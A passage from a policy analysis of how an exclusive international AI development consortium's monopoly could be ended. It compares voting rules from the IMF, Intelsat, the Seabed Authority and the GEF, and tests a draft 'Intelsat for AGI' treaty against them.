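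A treaty could avoid this by making the members' vote final. The duty to ban outside development would then end for everyone on a set date, and A's legislature could delay only the repeal of A's own ban. In the five-member example, A supplies 70 percent of the compute. If most of the world's chips were also in A's territory, A's ban would keep much of the monopoly in place after it had legally ended elsewhere. The delay would matter less if the compute were spread evenly.

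The treaty's drafters would also have to check what else ending the monopoly depended on. If the treaty granted exclusivity without saying how to end it, members would have to amend the treaty, and they would need the majority required for amendments even if they had agreed on a lower one for ending the monopoly. The 2010 IMF quota increase had the same problem, because it had a 70 percent condition but also depended on an amendment that needed 85 percent.

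The IMF's members could also lend it money while they waited. In 2015 about 32 countries had offered the IMF bilateral loans worth $418 billion, more than the $328 billion it had in quotas, and the United States had not joined them. Members of an exclusive AI consortium would have fewer alternatives if an opening were blocked, because the treaty would forbid them to develop frontier AI on their own. They could ask the consortium for better access to its models, but A might have a veto over that too, and they might then have to choose between leaving and breaking the rules.

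For that reason, the length of the IMF delays is a poor guide to how long an AI monopoly would last. Governments could tolerate a twelve-year delay to an SDR allocation that few of them thought urgent. A would face much more pressure if it were keeping other countries out of a valuable technology, and it might also have stronger reasons to resist. Congress acted within months in 2009, when a crisis made the IMF's resources seem important, but a crisis involving AI could just as easily persuade a legislature to keep the monopoly.

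A slow legislature would have the opposite effect under an expiry clause. If A needed a new law to consent to renewal, the monopoly could end because A's legislature left renewal out of a spending bill, even though nobody had decided that outside development was safe. Members could guard against this by having each legislature approve a range of future renewals when it ratified the treaty, much as American law lets the Treasury support SDR allocations up to a certain size.

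## How Intelsat's exclusive satellite system was opened to competitors

Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of governments and telecommunications companies that would build and run one satellite system for the whole world. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system and invested in it, and the United States started with more than half of the votes. By 2000, more than 200 commercial communications satellites were in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Only 19 belonged to Intelsat, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005). The commitment to one system ended in stages over thirty years rather than by a single vote, and weighted voting had little to do with it.

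### The American majority of 1964

The first negotiations were lopsided, according to Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study for the research group Forethought. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

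Each member's percentage share set both its part of the costs and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. COMSAT, a private American company, held that share and managed the system.

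Hadshar gives the American share as 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The annex to the agreement lists it as 61.0 percent, as printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). With that figure, the founders' shares add up to 100. Later members could receive at most 17 percent between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent. If it had started at 60.1, it could have fallen to 49.9, too low for a majority.

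The United States started with 61 percent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions, which needed a majority of the votes cast. It could not hold a meeting by itself, because the quorum was the largest member's votes plus 8.5 percentage points. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the terms for new members, required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 73.5 percent at the start. The United States could therefore veto these decisions, but it needed almost a third of the other members' votes to pass them.

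If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5. The reduction applied only to decisions about the type of satellite, budget categories, contracts and launches, and only for the first global system.

| | First 60 days | After 60 days, on those matters |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the United States needs from others | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Votes the others need to block | More than 26.5 | More than 30.5 |
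| Western Europe together (30.5) | Can block | Cannot block |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together (8.5) | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| Western Europe with any one of those three | Can block | Can block |

The voting numbers must have been chosen deliberately. A united Western Europe could delay a contract for 60 days, after which the United States could approve it if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. Even that delay required Britain, France and West Germany to all stay in the European group.

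New members then weakened the Europeans more than the Americans. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the full 12.5 points, and Western Europe could no longer block decisions even at the start. The United States kept its veto throughout, and would have kept it with any share above 43.75 percent, because the required majority moved with the largest member's share.

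According to Hadshar, most decisions were unanimous in practice. None of these rules covered whether members could build rival systems. The preamble committed them to a "single global commercial communications satellite system", but no article prohibited others. Schwartz (1986) reports in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* that the Europeans had wanted the right to set up their own systems when their national interest required it. To reach agreement, the negotiators relied on the wording of the preamble, a promise to renegotiate, and spoken assurances that members would use only Intelsat's satellites. People in Europe later described the commitment to a single system as a mere declaration of intent.

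The interim agreement had no expiry date, although Schwartz describes the arrangements as limited to five years. It was to remain in force until a permanent agreement replaced it. The target date for that was 1 January 1970, but the permanent agreement did not come into force until 12 February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three more years.

### The permanent agreement

Two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares, had to accept the permanent agreement. The United States could therefore have blocked it, but it accepted much less power than it had. Hadshar's explanation is that the Americans had promised to renegotiate in order to get a quick deal, and that they cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, which they had already made by 1971.

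In the negotiations, the United States asked members to promise not to establish, join or use any other satellites for international public traffic. A group led by France refused. Its members thought Intelsat gave too few contracts to companies outside the United States, and they feared for their sovereignty over communications. The Americans had also weakened their case by planning separate satellites for domestic use. The two sides compromised by letting members use separate systems after consulting Intelsat.

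The new agreement divided power between an Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote, and a Board of Governors, where votes were weighted by use of the satellites (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the Board's votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. The cap did not reduce what a member paid, so a member with half the use would have supplied half the capital but cast only 40 percent of the votes.

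The cap alone would not have ended the American veto on the Board, because substantive decisions required two-thirds of the votes and 40 percent is more than a third. But the Board could also approve a decision if all but three governors agreed, whatever their voting shares. On a board of 24, for example, 21 governors could overrule the United States, which would have needed three allies to block the decision.

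Neither rule governed most of the decisions about rivals. Article XIV of the agreement set different procedures for different kinds of traffic:

| Purpose of the separate system | Who made the finding | What the finding covered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | The Board | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | The Assembly, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and direct links between members |
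| Specialised services | The Assembly, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |
| National security alone | Nobody | Nothing |

The Assembly needed a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting to make a finding on significant economic harm. The United States had one vote, the same as Monaco. The Assembly had six months to reach a finding, which was only a recommendation. Article XIV required a member to provide information and consult the Assembly before going ahead with a separate system, but not to win the vote. Schwartz therefore overstates the requirement in summarising the compromise as allowing separate systems with the approval of two-thirds of the members. If neither side won two-thirds, the Assembly would have made no finding, and Article XIV did not require the member to wait longer.

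But Article XIV also required members to act in line with the preamble, whose stated aim was still a single system. Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, thought this might oblige them to refrain from some acts. The Assembly could expel a member that broke its obligations, again by a two-thirds vote. A government that consulted and then ignored the advice would have had a much better defence than one that refused to consult, which would have been a clear breach.

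### Regional systems and the harm test

The first separate systems were small or served traffic that Intelsat could not carry cheaply. Between 1974 and 1982 Intelsat considered an American maritime system, a European regional system, an Arab one, and Indonesia's Palapa satellites, which neighbouring countries also wanted to use. Algeria asked to use Intersputnik, the rival system the Soviet Union had launched in 1971, and the United States asked to use domestic satellites for services to nearby countries. Intelsat found no significant economic harm in any of these cases. National governments, alone or in regional groups, had decided to build or use the systems, and the vote in the Assembly, where each country had one vote, then made those decisions easier to defend politically.

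The test was easy to pass partly because nobody had defined it. The negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to a 1985 order of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), extracts of which are reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA. Under a procedure the Board adopted in 1977, Intelsat compared its projected costs and charges with and without the traffic that a rival would take. It also considered other relevant factors, such as the remoteness of the places Palapa would connect and the small size of Bermuda. Because Intelsat judged each system separately, a series of rivals was likely to pass even if together they took a lot of traffic.

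### The American decision of 1984

Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies asked the FCC for permission to run their own international satellites. The last was Pan American Satellite, or PanAmSat, which wanted to serve Latin America.

By then the United States had reasons to want competition. Intelsat charged all its members the same unit price for a given type of service, whatever their volume, which helped poorer countries with little traffic. Schwartz explains that this pricing worked well while one technology suited everybody. By the 1980s heavy users wanted more powerful satellites aimed at particular regions, and the option to buy capacity outright or lease it for years. The FCC suggested that Intelsat's duty to treat everyone alike tied it to technology less efficient for heavy users.

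On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems, and the FCC conditionally authorised them in July 1985. The United States opened its own market without first asking any Intelsat body. The 1962 US law that created COMSAT had reserved the right to do so, even though the country spent the next decade arguing for a single system.

The Reagan administration tried to limit the damage to Intelsat. The new companies could sell or lease capacity only for private networks and television, with no connection to the public telephone and telex networks that earned Intelsat most of its revenue. The FCC also proposed its own definition of significant economic harm, under which Intelsat's expected long-run revenue would have to be too low to pay its investors even the return on a risk-free investment. This lenient standard suited the United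 States, which was about to submit its own companies to the test.

Colino had proposed five questions as stricter criteria, including whether Intelsat could provide the service itself. The Board considered them in June 1985 but did not adopt them. The United States opposed any mechanical test and wanted to keep the case-by-case approach. This was the only important choice that fell to the Board, whose votes were weighted, and it left the test vague. Some supporters of the new systems argued that the test did not apply at all, because selling capacity in bulk was a specialised service, which the Assembly could examine only for technical compatibility.

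### PanAmSat, fibre and privatisation

PanAmSat needed a foreign government's agreement as well as an American licence, because a satellite link has two ends. Its first partner was Peru. The Assembly, in which members had equal votes, cleared the service in 1987, and PanAmSat launched its first satellite in June 1988. The vote mattered because a refusal would have embarrassed both governments and perhaps frightened off other partners. But the United States and Peru had already acted by then, and the vote could not have bound either of them.

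In the early 1990s the Assembly eased the test by agreeing to presume that a rival satellite did no significant harm if it carried no more than 100 circuits connected to the public telephone network. It later raised the limit to 1,250. During the same decade the United States lifted its own ban on such connections. Members again had equal votes in the Assembly's decisions, but the Assembly had little left to protect, because fibre-optic cables were taking over long-distance calls and Article XIV applied only to satellites.

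Hadshar notes that competition in rich countries then forced Intelsat to cut its prices everywhere, because it could not charge poor countries more. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of America's interest in winning over developing nations. In 2000 the US Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required Intelsat to become a private company. Congress could not rewrite a treaty among more than 140 states, so the Act threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States if it did not comply. The Assembly approved the change that November, and a private company took over the satellites in July 2001.

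No large investor could have blocked the necessary amendments alone. The amendments needed approval from either two-thirds of the states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of the states, regardless of their investment. Even so, they came into force only in November 2004, more than three years after the satellites had changed owners.

Privatisation alarmed many developing countries. Katkin reports that the poorest feared losing their only international connection, and that the new company had to guarantee them service at rates no higher than before. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to enforce this guarantee, with no satellites of its own. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that the company rejected the agreed basis for funding ITSO and set a much lower amount. That is one party's account, but the arrangement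 was weak from the start because ITSO depended on funding from the company it supervised. An AI consortium that promised poorer members cheap access after opening to competitors would need a separate source of funding to enforce that promise.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hadshar thinks Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build AGI, and that the differences between satellites and AGI do not undermine it. The study deals mainly with Intelsat's early years, and it is fairly persuasive about how to found a consortium. Intelsat had signed agreements two years after the initial legal commitment, and global coverage seven years after it. The case is a less reliable guide to how a monopoly on AI would end.

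The most important difference is that opening an AI monopoly early might let a dangerous model harm people in countries that had no part in the decision. A rival satellite could take Intelsat's revenue and indirectly raise costs for poor countries, but accountants could estimate that loss in advance, and governments could have made up for it with subsidies. A six-month consultation that ends in a recommendation was adequate for a dispute about revenue. It would be much too weak for a decision about safety, because a member could receive a unanimous warning and proceed anyway. An undefined test of harm would also be more dangerous for AI, since the largest member could propose a definition that its own companies were sure to meet.

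Exclusivity in AI would also have more legal force. Intelsat's members had promised to aim for a single system and to consult before building another. Under a proposal like MAGIC, member governments would have to prohibit frontier development at home, so one that licensed a competitor would be breaking the treaty. That might not stop the largest member. If most of the world's chips were on its territory, the others could protest or leave, but they might have no practical way to enforce the ban.

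Competition in satellites also depended on access to rockets. In the 1960s only the United States could launch a communications satellite for a Western ally. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on the condition that the two countries not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which later launched PanAmSat's first satellite. Rivals could therefore escape American control, but doing so took years and a great deal of public money. Advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck in AI. Hadshar points out that the United States depends on Taiwanese and Dutch companies to make them, so several members might be able to delay a competitor or help one.

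A satellite company had to find a willing government at the other end of the link, but an AI developer with enough chips doesn't need one. One state's decision to allow competitors could therefore affect every country at once.

Commercial pressure to open an AI monopoly to competitors would probably be greater too. Hadshar puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. Intelsat's largest user turned against the single system when equal prices and shared technology no longer suited it, and a large funder of an AI consortium could do the same. In 1964 American negotiators secured a veto that they could use to protect the system they wanted, but a veto would not have helped their successors get the competition they wanted twenty years later.

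An AI consortium could also face competition like that from fibre-optic cables. If its monopoly depended on a compute limit, it would lose that monopoly, without any vote, if outsiders learned to build equally capable systems below the limit. Lowering the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would help only if the consortium noticed the improvement in time and its members could agree on a new limit.

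## Limiting a large funder's veto

The United States accepted a cap on its Intelsat votes after it had made the choices it cared about most. A government that had to pay for an AI consortium at the start, before anyone had chosen a site or a safety policy, might insist on a veto. Its negotiators could argue that large funders won't join without one, that they bear most of the cost of a bad decision, and that tying votes to money brings in more money. These arguments are partly true, but they support a veto over spending more strongly than a veto over ending the monopoly.

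### Whether large funders need a veto to join

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more, and poor states reply that sovereign states are equal. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, blame such disputes on the difficulty of designing a rule that lets members decide efficiently and protects their legitimate interests. As Forethought summarises their argument, a higher required majority raises "decision costs", because more states have to agree, but lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. Governments that could lose a lot from an adverse vote, which may well include the largest funder, should therefore want a high required majority.

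Posner and Sykes rely on theory and a brief survey of the major voting systems. That can explain why a funder would want a veto, but not how often funders have stayed out because they lacked one. Some large funders have joined without one. The United States has too few votes at the International Development Association to block amendments alone. Donors also pay into the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, although none of them has a veto. But neither body controls anything as valuable as frontier AI, and a government might demand more from a consortium that did.

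The difficulty of enforcing votes is a better argument for a veto. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models countries that no outside authority can force to obey a vote. In the model, unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. If the other members outvoted A and A ignored the result, they would gain little and damage the treaty.

But this argument supports a veto for every member, and it supports a veto over renewing the monopoly more strongly than one over ending it. Renewal obliges A to go on enforcing a ban, which it might refuse to do, whereas ending the monopoly only releases A from that duty.

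### Whether votes bring in money

In *The Political Economy of IMF Voting Power and Quotas*, Blomberg and Broz (2013) argue that rich countries fund the IMF partly because their money buys votes. They model the IMF as an international government that taxes rich and poor economies to insure them against payments crises. A country's power in this government comes partly from informal influence and partly from votes, which rise with contributions.

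Let θ be the rich countries' share of world income, γ the strength of the link between contributions and votes, and α the cost of raising the money at home. If rich and poor countries have equal informal influence, the model's contribution rate τ simplifies to:

τ = γ(2θ − 1) ÷ [4α + 2γ(2θ − 1)]

Without the link, γ and the contribution rate are both zero. With it, the rate is positive because θ is more than half. For example, if θ is 0.8 and γ and α are both 1, the rate is 11.5 percent.

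The algebra supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The rate in the model is the one that maximises a sum of rich and poor incomes, weighted by power. A higher rate shifts weight towards the rich, whose incomes are larger, which raises the weighted sum. But a rich country's own income falls as the rate rises, and the model includes no other benefit from having votes, so it doesn't really explain why a rich country would choose to pay.

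Blomberg and Broz also analyse actual quotas up to 2003. Countries with a larger share of world income had larger quotas even after allowing for the IMF's formulas, and the effect was smaller under right-wing governments. But the IMF ties votes to quotas for every country in the data, so the results can't show what these countries would have paid without the tie.

Evidence from other institutions is mixed. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that contributions to the United Nations are progressive, even though members don't gain votes by paying more. But UN dues are compulsory, so they are weak evidence of what governments would volunteer. The GEF is a better test because its donors choose what to pledge. In 2022 they pledged about $5.3 billion for four years, which is substantial but far less than the projected cost of a single leading computing cluster in 2028.

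Funders may also care more about what an institution does than about their votes in it. *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund* (Broz and Hawes 2006) argues that members of the US Congress are more likely to support IMF funding if they represent more high-skilled workers or receive more campaign money from banks that lend abroad. A consortium might likewise attract money by offering computing time or early access to its models.

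Even if votes attract money, a veto is a poor way to sustain funding. Under a two-thirds rule, A could let its share fall from 40 percent to 34 percent and still have its veto.

### Who pays for a bad decision

The members that provide the IMF's money have a stake in how the Fund lends it. Blomberg and Broz quote Margaret Thatcher's refusal to put British deposits into "a bank which was totally run by those on overdraft". A funder of an AI consortium could reasonably make the same objection to being outvoted on budgets, new data centres or the sale of old ones.

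Ending the monopoly puts more than money at risk. If it ended too early or too late, much of the harm could fall on countries that had paid little or nothing and had few or no votes.

The largest funder, A, might profit from a delay in ending the monopoly. If A's companies sold chips and data-centre services to the consortium, every extra year would bring them guaranteed business. A would lose a lot if ending the monopoly destroyed the value of its investment. That is a reason to compensate A or let it recover its costs first, but it doesn't make A a good judge of whether the danger has passed.

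### Protection without a veto

The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives large states several kinds of protection without weighting their votes. A 1982 convention provided for the Authority, but the American delegation objected that the countries most affected by its decisions would have too little say in them. Governments changed the rules in 1994, hoping that every country would take part, according to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

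The new rules accommodated the United States by reserving a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state with the largest economy on the day the convention took effect (Wolfrum 1995, *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*). Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep its claim to the seat even if another economy overtook it.

The rules also gave the five largest contributors seats on a Finance Committee, which decides by consensus. The Council and the Assembly must base financial decisions on the committee's recommendations, so each of the five can block spending. This right lasts only until the Authority can cover its administrative costs without members' contributions. The rules also required the Council to treat early investors' exploration plans as approved if they applied in time with the right documents.

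An AI consortium could use both ideas. It could give A a veto over the budget while A paid much of the cost, and guarantee A's companies the right to apply for licences on the day exclusivity ended. Neither right would let A decide when to end exclusivity.

A right to leave is another common form of protection. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often where members vote by majority or by weight than where decisions need unanimity. They suggest that weak states join because they can leave if the rules become unfavourable to them. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, such clauses don't make withdrawal more likely.

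That finding may not carry over to an exclusive AI consortium. A small member could leave without doing much damage, but if A left with most of the world's chips, it could license frontier developers at home, which would end the monopoly in practice. A free right to leave would therefore come close to giving A the power to force opening. A long notice period would help only if the other members could enforce it.

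### Why the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority

The lack of weighted voting doesn't fully explain why the United States refused to join, though Forethought gives it as the reason. The 1994 changes left the votes unweighted, yet President Clinton accepted them and sent the treaty to the Senate that year. Approval needed two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate didn't hold a vote in the three decades that followed.

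Voting was one of the objections. A critic quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *Voting peculiarities of ITLOS do not inspire confidence* complained that the United States would have a seat on the Council but no veto. The critic overlooked four subjects on which the Council needs consensus, including amendments to the mining rules and the sharing of financial benefits. With a guaranteed seat, the United States could by itself block a decision on any of them.

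Other objections had nothing to do with voting, so weighted votes wouldn't have answered them. UNCLOS Debate's *Voting in ISA already beset by corruption and vote dilution* also lists fears of UN control over American industry, and of royalties that the Authority would pass on to other states. The episode is better evidence that a government may accept protection its legislature finds inadequate or never considers.

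### The five members under different rules

Members that want A's money and chips but not its veto can change the voting rule in several ways. The table applies some of these changes to the five members with 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 percent of the votes, and gives Coleman's measure of A's power to prevent action.

| Rule for ending exclusivity | Winning coalitions, out of 32 | A's power to prevent |
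|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the votes, no remedy | 9 | 100% |
| Two-thirds, with A capped at 30 percent | 8 | 75% |
| Two-thirds, with a third of all votes basic | 10 | 80% |
| 60 percent of the votes and three of five members | 12 | 83% |
| Two-thirds, but no member can block alone | 10 | 80% |
| Two-thirds of the votes that remain without A's | 10 | 0% |
| One vote each, three of five | 16 | 38% |
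| One vote each, four of five | 6 | 67% |

All the remedies end A's veto, but they differ a good deal in how easy they make opening. Members who want opening to be difficult can make it so without giving A a veto. For example, they could require at least four of the five members to agree, which only six coalitions could satisfy.

### Caps and basic votes

Capping A at 30 percent of the votes and sharing its other ten points equally among the other four members gives B 22.5 percent, C and D 17.5 each, and E 12.5. Those four then have 70 percent between them and can end exclusivity without A.

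The cap limits A's veto less than this suggests, because A can still block with any one ally. Even with E, the smallest, A has 42.5 percent of the vote. If E depends on A for chips, A may easily get its support.

The cap also strengthens B. A and B are each critical in six of the eight winning coalitions, so each has 27 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, although A's contribution earned it twice as many votes as B before the cap. B would have good reason to support this remedy, and A would have little reason to contribute above the cap. A might instead pay part of E's contribution, which would give more votes to a friendly member below the cap.

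Posner and Sykes favour a more radical idea, quadratic voting, in which the price of votes is the square of their number. Two votes cost four units and ten votes cost 100. They think it may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon. A consortium could borrow the principle by setting each member's votes in proportion to the square root of its contribution. If contributions were 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10, the largest funder would have 29 percent of the votes and no veto. However, two allies that each contributed 20 would together get about 40 percent more votes than one member that contributed 40, so the rule would reward any member that could split its contribution.

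Basic votes dilute a large funder's share more gently. If a fraction *b* of all votes is basic, A has 40 − 20*b* percent of the total, so *b* has to reach a third before A loses its veto. With more members, a smaller fraction would be enough, because A would get a smaller part of the basic votes. With 100 members, it would be about 17 percent.

The IMF's basic votes are much too few to remove the American veto. Blomberg and Broz calculate that the United States still had 16.75 percent of the votes after the IMF tripled basic votes. At the current American quota share, basic votes would have to make up about 14 percent of all votes, instead of 5.5, to bring the United States down to 15. The main drawback is that members that pay almost nothing would gain voting share at the expense of every large contributor, including those that never threatened to block anything.

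Some organisations set the total number of votes each group of members holds. As Wolfrum described it in 1995, the International Fund for Agricultural Development gave 600 votes to its OECD members as a group, 600 to its OPEC members and 600 to other developing countries. Each group had a third of the votes, so a group of funders couldn't block a two-thirds decision alone, even if all its members voted together. According to Forethought, the World Bank's investment insurer, MIGA, adds votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

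### Double majorities

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, and its participants agreed in April 1992 to restructure it, according to the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. If its Council can't reach consensus and holds a formal vote, a proposal needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of donors that have given 60 percent of total contributions. Developing countries are numerous enough to block a proposal together, and donors can jointly block one through their share of contributions. A donor would need more than 40 percent of contributions to block a proposal alone, and none has come near that. The Council's seats also reflect both numbers and contributions, with 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries and two for central and eastern Europe and the former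 Soviet Union, according to the GEF's *Rules of Procedure* (2024).

Under the same rule, the five-member consortium would need at least 60 percent of the votes and three of its five members to end exclusivity. B, C, D and E have exactly 60 percent, so they can do this without A. A and B also have 60 percent together, but they can't do it alone because they are only two members. A would regain its veto if its share rose even slightly above 40 percent.

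The lower vote requirement ends the veto here, and the member count has no part in that. A second condition can only make a decision harder to pass. The IMF's rule for amendments is also a double majority, for example, and it leaves the American veto intact. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) proposed a double majority for every IMF decision, and deliberately left powerful members able to protect themselves through their weighted votes. This would have let small members block more decisions together without taking a veto from anyone. (The "Intelsat for AGI" draft has a separate rule for its founding members.)

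Double majorities can also make contributions matter less than intended. Under the 60 percent rule, B, C, D and E each have 15 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index, although B has twice as many votes as E, so B might question why it should pay more than E.

The Council of the European Union has a more precise remedy. Most of its decisions need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. According to Forethought, a proposal that falls short on population still passes unless at least four members vote against it, so the three largest can't block it alone. If the consortium required at least two members to block a proposal, it would add only one winning coalition (B, C, D and E) to the nine that can already reach two-thirds, and A would keep its 40 percent for every other purpose. This might be the easiest of these rules for A to accept, though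 A would again need only one ally to block a proposal.

### Separate chambers

The Seabed Authority's Council has chambers for states with different interests in mining. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters. The remaining developing countries on the Council form a larger chamber. Wolfrum explains that most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the Council members voting, and that they fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. Three members of any four-seat chamber can therefore block a decision, whereas members without a chamber would need 13 votes if all 36 members voted. As a consumer, the United States would have to persuade two of the other three consumers to block a decision with it.

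The number of votes needed to stop a plan depends on the default outcome. According to the text reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, a mining plan recommended by an expert commission goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in each chamber, reject it. Two members of a four-seat chamber can therefore save the plan by voting against rejection.

The exporters' seats are the most useful part of this arrangement for AI. Exporters have them because new mines could hurt their trade, not because they paid for seabed mining. A consortium could similarly give a chamber to countries that would share the risks of opening but had contributed little funding. This is one of the few ways to give such countries real influence without giving each a veto.

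Bräuninger used a model to predict the outcomes that the Authority's chambers and a single vote would produce between 1996 and 2002. The chambers' predicted outcomes were more likely to be stable and to have the support of the states the Authority most needed. But commercial seabed mining hadn't begun, so the chambers had yet to decide anything as valuable as a monopoly on AI.

Chambers also increase the number of groups that can block a decision, and states will argue over who belongs in each. Wolfrum points out that one way to qualify for the consumers' chamber is to account for more than 2 percent of world consumption, but that the text left unclear whether this meant consumption of any one mineral or an average across them. Defining a "major compute provider" in an AI treaty would be harder. If only A met the definition, it would be the sole member of its chamber and would regain its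 veto.

### Abstention by interested members

Some institutions stop members from voting on their own cases. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, although the Council has rarely applied the rule in recent decades. When EU governments vote on whether to fine a euro-area country over its budget, they don't count that country's vote.

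If A had to abstain, the treaty would also have to leave A's votes out of the total. Otherwise no proposal to end exclusivity could pass, because it would still need two-thirds of all votes and the other four would have only 60 percent. Without A's votes, the requirement is two-thirds of 60, or 40. C, D and E together have exactly 40, so B has no veto. If the threshold were 67 percent instead of two-thirds, the requirement would be 40.2 and B would have a veto.

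Deciding who has an interest is harder. A's companies may profit from the monopoly, but B's may be waiting to compete with it. If both had to abstain, C, D and E would have 40 votes between them, and a proposal would need 26.7 of those. C and D would then each have a veto, because the other two members' votes would fall short of 26.7.

Members would also be tempted to accuse one another of a conflict of interest just before a close vote. A narrow test would help, such as whether a member's companies earn more than a stated sum from the consortium. Even so, the rule would exclude the member whose cooperation mattered most. It seems better suited to choosing the experts who assess the danger, or to awarding contracts, than to ending exclusivity.

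### One vote for each member

The members could also give the decision to a separate body where each has one vote, as Intelsat did for most questions about rival systems. A would then have one vote in five, and any three members could end exclusivity. For example, C, D and E could end it together, having supplied a combined 45 percent of the money and 25 percent of the compute.

In a larger consortium, the gap between what members pay and how much say they have could be much wider. Blomberg and Broz note that the G7 countries have 43 percent of the IMF's votes but make up less than 4 percent of its members. Giving states equal votes also gives their citizens unequal voting power. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) quotes the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo, who in 1945 defended the great powers' veto in the Security Council by saying that one vote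 per country gave a citizen of Iceland the voting power of 1,120 Americans or 3,600 Chinese. Lockwood Payton points out that the same reasoning would have given India more votes than Britain or France.

A large funder might also recover its veto informally. Lockwood Payton argues that states in the voting minority, including major powers, push for decisions by consensus. The World Trade Organization can decide by majority vote, with one vote per member, but it almost always decides by consensus. If A's support were important enough, the other members might get into the habit of waiting for it. The treaty could guard against this by requiring a recorded vote on a fixed date.

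A would have to accept any of these limits before it joined, because it could probably block a later amendment that imposed one. The other members might therefore offer A a temporary veto. The largest contributors to the Seabed Authority keep their seats on its Finance Committee only while the Authority needs members' money. A's veto over opening could similarly end once the consortium's revenue covered its costs. But that would give A a reason to keep the revenue low, so the treaty should also set a deadline for ending the veto.

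## Testing a draft treaty for an exclusive AGI project

The appendix to William MacAskill's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) is a draft treaty that allocates votes by contribution and includes an interim period. MacAskill, a philosopher, modelled the proposed consortium on Intelsat and called it "Intelsat for AGI". He also posted the note on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026).

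MacAskill calls the proposal tentative and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. He made it concrete so that others could criticise it. The gaps below are therefore poor evidence of what he wanted, though a treaty drafter would have to fix them.

### Shares and votes

The draft has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan matters too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The consortium would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and votes would follow equity:

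| Holder | Percent of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers (countries, companies, individuals) | 23 | Countries only |

A non-member is in good standing if it has not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. These countries split half of the 10 points equally and the other half by population. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members' shares carry no votes. But it also makes votes proportional to equity, with an exception only for companies and individuals.

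The draft doesn't divide the 15 points among the eight founders. An equal split would give each just under 1.9. A split by size of economy would give New Zealand well under 1 percent. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get seats on the governing board, so New Zealand could be a founder without a seat.

Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core of the plan, with other countries getting real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Whether ending the monopoly is one of those decisions depends on the method proposed.

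### Five routes to opening

The draft has no clause on ending exclusivity but contains at least five ways to loosen it. Three of them are among its nine examples of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes.

| Route | What outsiders could then do | Listed as a major decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty | Whatever the amendment allows | Yes |
| Raise the compute limit of 10^27 operations | Train models up to the new limit without permission | No |
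| Approve an outside training run | Carry out that run, under oversight | No |
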